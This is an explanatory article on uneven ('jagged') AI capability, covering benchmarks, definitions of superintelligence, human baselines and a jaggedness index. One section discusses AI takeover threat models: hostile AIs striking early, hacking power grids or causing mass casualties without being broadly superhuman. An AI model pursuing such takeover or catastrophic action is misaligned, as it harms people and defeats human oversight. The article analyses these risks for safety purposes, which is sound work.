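# Uneven superhuman AI capability and the thresholds at which it becomes strategically decisive

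## Uneven AI capability and what "superintelligence" means

An AI system has uneven, or "jagged", capability when its strengths and weaknesses across tasks differ markedly from those of humans. The leading systems of 2026 fit that description well. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that people had tried and failed to prove since 1859. He found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One week earlier, researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance and several universities had published a test of easy questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The best AI model tested solved about a quarter of the counting questions, even with three tries at each.

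Systems like these beat nearly everyone at some tasks and lose to ordinary people at others, so neither "human-level" nor "superintelligent" describes them accurately. Either label would also leave open whether they are dangerous.

The mathematical half of the contrast is well supported. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it within a day, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). According to the International Business Times, in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics.

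For ByteDance's visual perception test, *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if three ordinary people, working separately, all answered it correctly from the picture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outscored seven other models, solving 65.6% of the 2,876 questions in at least one of three tries, and 27.5% of those on counting. But Su and colleagues also removed questions that models had already mastered, so these scores are weak evidence of how well AI sees in general.

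*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on a second test, which uses pictures that a person has to keep looking back at, for instance to follow one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which topped most leaderboards for reasoning and coding at the time, scored 3.5%. AI agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. These results are from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

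None of these examples tested the same system on both tasks. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and the picture tests used publicly available models. The contrast is therefore better supported for the current generation of AI than for any single model. It is also easy to exaggerate the contrast. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the top five models get 96% to 98% of elementary questions right on a single try, and that their main difficulty is getting them right every time.

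### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The observation that AI capability is uneven is much older than the word for it. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult largely because humans are not very good at it. If that is right, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

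Moravec's paradox explains the Riemann-and-eggs contrast well, but it doesn't explain every gap in AI capability. The Indian Express reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. The chatbots recommended walking. The question requires only a little common sense about what a repair shop is for, with no image to interpret and no object to move. A few months earlier, AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Math Olympiad.

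The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023, with a working paper on an experiment with management consultants. A journal later published the paper as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The experiment involved 758 knowledge workers at the Boston Consulting Group, who had either no AI, access to OpenAI's GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the AI, the people using it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On one complex managerial task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than people without it.

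GPT-4 and those percentages are long out of date, but the image of an uneven boundary around what AI can do has lasted. Of two neighboring tasks that a professional would call equally difficult, one may fall inside the boundary and the other outside. The consultants could not tell in advance which tasks fell inside, though this was their own field, and they tended to rely on the AI too much.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a social media post on July 25, 2024. Three minutes later, Ethan Mollick, one of the consultant study's researchers, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026), who traced the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the paper probably inspired the coinage.

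The two phrases describe slightly different things. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured people working with an AI, while Karpathy wrote about the models themselves. Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and models that could recognize thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. (Recognizing dogs and flowers is also perception, so this is another awkward fit for Moravec.) Karpathy did not consider the failures fundamental. He attributed them largely to the models' lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a sense of what they do and do not know, and expected better training to help.

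Karpathy pointed out in the post that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. This is why an employer can learn something from a single word like "bright". We can assume that someone who can follow a proof in number theory can also count the cups on a table. That inference fails for an AI system, so single words for its overall level lose much of their meaning.

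### Superintelligence, general and domain-specific

The usual definition of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the idea. He tentatively defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller 2025, *AI as IA*). The definition leaves open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious.

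The definition also doesn't specify how large a margin counts as "greatly", or whether "humans" means the average adult or the best specialist alive. For an uneven system, the crucial terms are "virtually" and "of interest". "Virtually" allows for a few gaps, but it is unclear how many. "Of interest" leaves the choice of domains to whoever is judging. Someone who cares about scientific discovery might exclude egg-counting as irrelevant, but someone who wants a robot to work in a kitchen could hardly do that.

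Bostrom also allowed for a more limited kind of superintelligence, which Erler and Müller call "domain-specific". These systems vastly surpass people in particular cognitive domains but are of no use outside them. Their examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level. A plainer term is "narrow superhuman system".

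A model like Claude or GPT-6 fits neither description. It fails at too many ordinary tasks to exceed humans in virtually all domains, unless the list of domains is cut very short. But it is also far more general than Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The same model that works on number theory can also write software, summarize a contract, and give advice, sometimes bad, about getting a car to the repair shop. Like AlphaZero, it is superhuman in some areas, but unlike AlphaZero, it is also broadly competent, though with gaps.

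An intermediate label is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. The label has limited use here because it suggests a system about as good as a person at most things, whereas an uneven system may be far better than a person at half of them and worse at the rest. People also disagree about which humans to compare with and how many tasks to include. Researchers have tried to make the term more precise with graded schemes, such as Levels of AGI from Google DeepMind.

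Bostrom expected early AIs to have profiles of strengths and weaknesses very unlike those of biological minds. He even suggested that an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence within a short time, might begin with a system that was below human level in most respects but particularly good at coding and AI research. The famous definition of superintelligence therefore describes an endpoint, and it is not much use for classifying the uneven systems we should expect before then.

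### Decisive and major strategic advantage

All of these labels compare a system with people. Describing its power requires separate terms, starting again with Bostrom's. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and anything else that matters, large enough to let an AI achieve complete world domination.

That is a very high bar. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala proposed a lower one, a major strategic advantage, which requires only advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more.

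An AI could destroy human civilization without ever having a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Suppose its attack also wiped out the power stations and data centers it runs on. The AI would no longer exist, so it could not dominate anything afterward, but it would plainly have had a major strategic advantage.

Sotala had a practical reason for wanting the lower bar. If several hostile AIs exist, each runs the risk that another will move first, so it may do best to act early, even with poor odds of winning. Such an attempt could fail as a takeover and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Sotala adds that a catastrophe of this size could weaken institutions and make coordination harder, leaving the world less able to deal with the next out-of-control system.

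Neither definition requires the AI to be superhuman at everything, or strictly speaking at anything. The "advantages" can include money, weapons, or access to the right computers.

### Two questions with separate answers

Anyone judging an uneven system therefore has to decide both what to call it and whether it is capable enough to be strategically relevant. A system is strategically relevant if it could shift power on a large scale or make a catastrophe possible, whether or not it is superhuman in every domain.

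People often confuse superhuman ability in some fields with general superintelligence, as in the reaction to the Riemann proof. The hypothesis had a symbolic place in the AI debate because Bostrom's book imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes two interpretations of the news. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The other interpretation is that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and the world could end up with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

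An AI can fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and still be dangerous. Being unable to plan a wedding would disqualify a system under that definition, or at least count against it, but breaking into a power grid does not require that skill. Sotala makes the same point more generally in response to critics who dismiss concerns about superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. Sotala argues that an AI would need to excel only in the dimensions that give it the ability to do great harm, which he calls crucial capabilities.

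An AI's strategic importance does not always match its capability relative to humans. AlphaZero is far better than any human at Go, but this has had no effect on the balance of power. Sotala notes that whoever is authorized to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only human intelligence. An AI given that authority would be strategically relevant immediately, even if it scored below the average officer on every test.

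Part of the reason is that the name depends on the system and the people it is compared with, while the system's importance also depends on the rest of the world. According to Sotala, how much skill at designing biological weapons would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defenses against them are. A model could become more dangerous over a year without any change in its abilities, because a government let its defenses weaken or a company expanded the model's access.

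Any weakness counts against calling a system superintelligent, but it limits the system's power only if the system's plans depend on the missing ability and nothing else can supply it. In Zhang and colleagues' results, letting agents write their own image-analysis code made up part of their deficit in perception, though at best they still failed about half the items. A human accomplice with normal eyesight could presumably make up the rest. Other weaknesses may not be so easy to cover. An AI with superhuman hacking skill might still give itself away through a basic mistake that no human hacker would make.

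## Choosing the human standard for "superhuman"

Anyone who calls an AI system superhuman has to choose which people to compare it with, what tools they may use, how much time and money each side gets, and how often the system has to win. Changing any of these choices can reverse the verdict, and people who make the claim often leave them unstated. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviewed such claims about language systems and concluded that the tests were too unfair to the human side to support them. The same tests also could not show that people were still ahead.

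### Which humans

The lowest bar in common use is the typical adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, because most real-world work requires abilities that people develop through education. This sample excludes a large part of humanity. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) favors the whole world population instead, and criticizes AI researchers for usually comparing their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers.

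On their scale, the difficulty of a question is

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly. If the base $B$ is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues had a language model extrapolate from the groups who took existing tests, and they could check its estimates only within populations that had data. A system would presumably rank higher on this standard than on Burnell's, since the world's population has had less schooling than Burnell's sample.

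The typical adult is a poor standard for specialized work. Most adults know no molecular biology, so beating them at it proves little. Evaluators therefore compare models with experts, but "expert" is a vague term. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, and how the developers recruited them.

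It also matters whether the standard is a typical expert or the best one. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data science competition in which three AI agents working without human help placed 9th, 10th and 11th among 29 teams, but were well below the top human teams in every domain. The agents would count as superhuman if the standard were the median team, but not if it were the best team.

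*TasteVal* (2026), a test of research taste (skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results), uses a demanding version of the expert standard. Its creators recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. That baseline is still some way below the best researcher alive. The maximum human score is generally an awkward standard because it tends to rise as more people take the test, and Burnell and colleagues note that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

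### Tools, speed, cost and reliability

At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same tools. They say that crediting a model with the abilities of the software around it is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Some tools also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet, a quiz on historical events no longer measures its memory.

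*TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI coding model as the AI systems but forbade them to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, the skills being tested. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build and improve AI agents, was more permissive. Its human participants could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent they competed against. The agent trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks.

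That result compares an AI with a person who has the same AI, so it suggests that people could still add something but doesn't show how they would have done alone. The comparison is also lopsided because it sets the better of two human attempts against the average of three successful runs by the agent.

Speed can also affect whether a system counts as superhuman. A driving system that identifies every hazard too late is worse than a human driver, however accurate it is. Cost can matter too, and because it falls over time, the answer can depend on the date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An ability that only a few companies can afford to demonstrate now may by then be cheap enough for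 almost anyone to use.

Tests can also require different levels of reliability from people and models. The ByteDance picture test required three correct answers out of three from people, but only one out of three from models. Whether this is too generous to models depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If a computer can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof in Lean, one success in a thousand attempts may be enough. A hacker who gets caught after one failed attempt needs to be much more consistent.

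### Grades within a single domain

Once an evaluator has settled these choices, the result need not be a simple yes or no. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, offers a set of grades for performance in one domain:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its human operators cannot | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
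| Infrahuman | The AI is weaker overall but makes some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | The AI wins sometimes and loses sometimes | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The AI performs as well as exceptionally good humans | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | The AI always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
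| Efficient | Human advice does not improve the AI's performance | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI is better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that shock experts | Arithmetic at speed; Go programs in 2017 |
| Optimal | Perfect performance | Checkers programs in 2007 |

The human standard changes between the examples, though this is never stated. The 1991 home computer counts as par-human because its opponent is a strong amateur, but it would presumably have been infrahuman against a master.

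A companion entry, Arbital's *Superintelligent*, adds a grade for "weakly superhuman" systems, which are better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. An uneven system can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, a model might outperform every specialist on nine problems out of ten, then make an error on the tenth that an ordinary person would have avoided.

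An AI is "efficient" in a domain if people cannot improve its performance by advising it. For years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. Arbital dates the end of that period to around 2016 but notes that the date needs a better source. A chess program can be strongly superhuman without being efficient if it plays far better than any master but still makes some moves that a master can see are wrong.

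Efficiency matters for predicting what an AI will do. Suppose a person can see that plan $\pi_1$ would serve the AI's goal $U$ better than plan $\pi_0$:

$$E[U \mid \pi_0] < E[U \mid \pi_1]$$

An efficient AI will then almost certainly not choose $\pi_0$, but it may choose $\pi_1$ or something better that the person hasn't thought of. This reasoning is unsafe for an uneven system, which may overlook an option that is obvious to us. The chatbots that recommended walking to the car repair shop are a harmless example.

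Optimal performance need not be superhuman. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a little practice, and two perfect players always draw, so a perfect program cannot beat a competent person. To allow for such cases, Arbital defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. This is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all" domains because it permits no gaps.

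All these grades work best where there are real contests, as in chess. Exams are a poor substitute. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that GPT-4's high score on the bar exam did not mean it could practice law as well as a human. The exam is informative about people because those who score well also tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs.

### From the median human to a whole research field

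Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are already superhuman in many respects.

Their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far higher: an ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all domains. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, a total of at least a hundred thousand person-years, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, and perhaps ten times faster or more. A system that only matches experts across a broad range of tasks falls between the two bars.

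The 2010 technology cutoff keeps the human standard fixed. Otherwise, the standard would rise as people gained better tools, textbooks and education. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. But because of the cutoff, the standard doesn't measure how an AI would fare against people today, who have AI tools of their own. That comparison is usually the relevant one for judging the balance of power.

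Nobody is going to run an experiment with tens of thousands of experts and computers from 2010, so an evaluator would have to look for substitutes, such as problems that a whole field has tried and failed to solve.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This is close to Arbital's efficiency, extended from one domain to general intelligence. They rejected it partly because it may be a much higher standard, since people might be able to add something even to AI systems that are already far beyond them. They also found the name misleading, because humans would still be needed to get outputs from the system that humans find useful and worthwhile.

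To justify leaving both bars fairly rough, they appeal to the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It averages a system's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $\mu$ is a task, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the system's expected total reward on that task. $K(\mu)$ is the task's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most.

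This formula doesn't refer to humans. It describes a continuum from very simple systems, past people, to a theoretical maximum, and Genewein and colleagues argue that the exact positions of AGI and ASI on it matter less than the large distance between them. They don't use the score literally, and nobody could, because no program can compute $K$ for every task. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, adds that its value depends on the reference machine that runs the programs. A single average also hides unevenness, since two systems could have the same score and fail at completely different things.

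Hernández-Orallo based a practical test on a related, computable quantity that combines a program's length and running time. Test-takers have to continue a sequence, and the difficulty of each question, measured in bits, doesn't depend on how well people do. Across twelve language models, success fell as this difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Such a scale could still rank AI systems when the questions are too hard for any person, but people would have to take the test to establish whether a given score is superhuman.

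### Beating every person and beating a team

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, take a different approach in an economic model of firms that employ people and AI. They describe each worker by a list of productive skills plus one further ability, coordination, which is how well the worker works with others. They then define several kinds of AI:

- A *supercompetent* AI is better than the best human in every productive skill.
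- A *supercooperative* AI coordinates so well that output per worker in an all-AI firm keeps growing without limit as the firm adds copies.
- A *superintelligent* AI dominates the convex hull of human capabilities.
- A *minimal AGI* lies inside that convex hull.

The convex hull is the set of average skill profiles that mixes of people could reach. To dominate it, an AI has to be at least as good as every mix in every skill, including coordination. An average can't exceed its highest member, so the AI has to match the best human in each skill separately.

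Their own illustration has two productive skills, coding and writing. Coders have the profile (9, 1), writers (1, 9), and coordinators, who are weak at both but good at helping others work together, (1, 1). A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

A low score in one skill pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, so a coder or a writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8. An equal mix of coders and writers averages (5, 5) and has a competence of 5. An AI at (4, 4) has a competence of 4, which is more than double that of any individual but less than that of a balanced human team. In these two skills it lies inside the hull, so it could be a minimal AGI. An AI at (10, 10) would be supercompetent, and also superintelligent if it coordinated at least as well as the best human.

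Imas and colleagues give each AI in this illustration equal skill in coding and writing, but an uneven AI is harder to classify. Suppose an AI has the profile (20, 5), more than twice as good as the best coder but well below the best writer. Its competence is 8, higher than that of any individual or human team. Yet the definitions have no term for it. It is neither supercompetent nor superintelligent, because a human writer is still better at writing, and it isn't a minimal AGI, because no mix of people reaches 20 in coding.

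People would also still be useful to this AI. A team with one writer for every two copies of the AI averages about (13.7, 6.3), which raises competence from 8 to about 8.7. This gain depends on the assumption that output suffers when either skill is weak. If the job were nearly all coding, adding the writer would make the team worse at it.

Supercooperation is an absolute threshold, unlike the other definitions. In the illustration, the most productive size for a firm with average coordination $\bar{y}_*$ is

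$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-\bar{y}_*} - 1$$

Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their firms work best with six people. At 0.95 the best size is 34, at 0.99 it is 174, and above 1 firm size has no limit. An AI could coordinate better than any human and still fall short of 1. In the illustration, an ASI has to beat everyone at both skills and at coordination, and also exceed 1 in coordination, whereas the formal definition of superintelligence only requires it to dominate the hull.

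The formal definition sets a much lower bar than *From AGI to ASI* sets for ASI, though Legg is an author of both. The formal definition compares an AI's profile with the average profile of a group, while *From AGI to ASI* compares the AI's results with everything that tens of thousands of experts could produce together. An AI that narrowly beat the best human at every skill would pass the first test but might well fail the second.

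### Should humans be the standard at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using human intelligence as the standard. They argue that it is specialized for tasks that mattered to our evolution, rather than general, and that it feels general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a modern chess program, and we call him good because humans as a whole are bad at it.

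One proposal would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Its proponents measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, because they think no fixed list of skills can be long enough.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that the claim about human generality confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but most possible problems have no pattern and no use to anyone, so a person or machine could be hopeless at nearly all of them and still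 be general in the sense that most people care about.

The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues also depends on a human standard. The phrase "exceed humans" still leaves open which humans are meant and what tools they have. The proposal further requires that tasks be useful, but they acknowledge that they have not defined usefulness precisely.

Speed of learning is still worth measuring alongside present skill. Measuring only present skill would understate the risk from a system that is mediocre at hacking today but could master it in an afternoon. Present skill matters too, because a system that can already break into a power grid is dangerous even if it never learns anything else.

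*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the assumption that AI progresses along a single line from narrow to general to superintelligent. The paper predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with surprising errors, sometimes within a single domain. If so, whether AI counts as superhuman even in one domain can depend on which human standard is used.

### The Riemann proof under two standards

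The version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis looks superhuman when measured against the best individual mathematicians, at least at this kind of problem. It arguably did better than a large organization too, since the whole field had failed to find a proof.

Under the efficiency standard, the same system does not qualify as superhuman, because Levent Alpöge's advice apparently still improved the result. To find out how much his advice helped, someone would have to give Claude the problem again without Alpöge's help or access to the finished proof.

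## Measuring an uneven capability profile

A system's capability profile is its measured performance in each of a chosen set of domains, usually relative to people. An evaluator needs this profile to describe the whole system, because calling it superhuman at proving theorems describes it in only one domain. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for building a profile and reducing it to a single number, the jaggedness index. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, which makes it easy to see what the index leaves out.

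### Choosing domains and a baseline

A profile can show a gap between two domains only if the evaluator lists them separately. The evaluator could list cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge. Leading theories of human intelligence have about ten to twenty top-level categories, few enough to take in at a glance. But it is unclear whether an AI that scores high on memory will do well at jobs that depend on memory, and a list based on the human mind may omit things that AI systems can do and people can't.

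Practical skills, such as coding, writing and persuasion, are easier to interpret, and many existing tests measure them. But there are so many that a readable profile has to leave most of them out. A US government database lists 232 work activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills.

An evaluator can also list the tasks that people use AI for, which Morris and colleagues call "deployed impacts". They think policymakers might find this especially valuable, but a use appears in the data only after people have adopted it. That delay is a serious defect for judging catastrophic risk, because an AI's skill at designing pathogens would show up only after people had used it. A list of practical skills seems best for strategic questions, since it can include hacking and AI research as separate items.

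How finely the list divides capabilities also matters, because a single entry for "spatial reasoning" would hide the differences that *FlowBench* (2026) found. On questions about real images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, but on questions about simulated scenes, people did better than all the base models. GPT-6 Astra's lead on the real images was 7.0 percentage points for relations, such as which object is closer, and 14.3 points for distance thresholds, which people find unnatural to judge from a picture. These comparisons are rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

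Because people's abilities are also uneven, Morris and colleagues use a group average as the human baseline, taken from either representative adults or experts in the task. They count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as the group's. For simplicity, they compare a model without tools to people without tools, though in practice both will usually have them.

### Calculating the jaggedness index

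Scores on different tests have different units, so the procedure converts each one into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the human average, and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation. The rest of the formula limits the result to between $-C$ and $C$. Morris and colleagues suggest $C = 3$. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman ability could outweigh everything else in the profile, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score.

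The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{z}'$ is their mean. $J$ is 0 if the model is equally far from the human average on every task, and it cannot exceed $C$.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, AIME 2025 (a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high school students) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

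| Model | Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the visual z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. Neither reaches 3, so neither is clipped. Their mean is 0.49 and each lies about 1.50 from it, so $J$ is 1.50. With two tasks, $J$ is always half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean is 1.38 and $J$ is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91.

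By this measure the newer model is stronger and more even, because its visual reasoning improved much more than its mathematics. But both models are now old, and two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method.

The example also mixes two baselines, because Morris and colleagues treat the people who take the AIME as experts, while the visual puzzles have a more ordinary human baseline. Measured against most adults, who would score close to zero on the AIME, both models would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and $J$ would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. $J$ would still fall, but the amount of unevenness would be quite different.

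The tests also have maximum scores. A perfect AIME score gives a z-score of 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, so any model that gets perfect scores on both will have a $J$ of 0.47, however uneven its abilities are beyond them. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.20 out of 15 on AIME, so part of the apparent smoothing may be due to the easier test leaving little room for higher scores.

### What the index hides

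Clipping scores at 3 is the most serious flaw for strategic questions, because the clipped profile can't show whether a system is superhuman or by how much. If ability follows a normal distribution, about one person in 740 scores at least 3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight billion people would be at about 6.3. An AI that matches the best hacker in a small town and one that is better than every hacker alive would both get a 3.

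Clipping can also make a system look smoother as it becomes more uneven. Suppose an AI's z-score for hacking rises from 3 to 30 while its z-score for visual reasoning rises from −1 to 0. The true gap between them grows from 4 to 30, but $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which would set it at 2.3 or 3.1, but this would not solve the problem. They also mention median absolute deviation, a measure of spread less affected by outliers.

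Even without clipping, $J$ doesn't show which domain is high. An AI at 2.29 in hacking and 0.47 in poetry has the same $J$ as one with the scores reversed, though only the first would be a security concern. $J$ also doesn't depend on the overall level, so it is 0 both for a system two standard deviations below people at everything and for one two standard deviations above.

Morris and colleagues offer the index as a summary to use alongside the full profile, so none of this contradicts them. They recommend watching which spikes grow fastest, so that governments can strengthen vulnerable sectors such as power grids in time. Tracking that growth requires the individual, unclipped scores. Standard deviations also lose their meaning far beyond the human range, where reporting what the system did, such as which problem it solved and at what cost, is more informative.

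### Ceilings and floors

Even a single domain's score can conceal a large difference between what a model can do at its best and what it does every time. Its ceiling is what it achieves in at least one of several tries. Its reliability floor is what it achieves in all of them. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chances over $k$ tries are

$$\text{at least one success} = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{every try succeeds} = p^k$$

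With $p = 0.97$ and four tries, the chance of at least one success is almost exactly 100%, and the chance that all four tries succeed is 89%. The difference grows with the length of the task. A plan with 100 steps, each of which works 97% of the time, would succeed only about 5% of the time, unless the AI could notice and repair its mistakes.

Humanity's First Exam is designed to measure this difference with elementary questions, on which the best models score 96% to 98% in a single try. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social media posts about AI blunders, then wrote new questions that were easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and shocking for an advanced model to get wrong. In one, the model must list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. At least one of five models also had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries. The finished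 test has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions.

The top five of the 18 models reached 100% on the lenient standard, which measures their ceiling. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of the questions, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two standards ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The leading models evidently have the abilities the questions require but do not always use them successfully.

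Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused failures.

"Floor" can also mean, more broadly, the level a system reaches even in its weaker domains, which some researchers use to assign it a level of AGI. A model could be perfectly reliable at elementary questions and still have a low floor in this broader sense, for example because it is mediocre at law.

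### Unevenness in paid work

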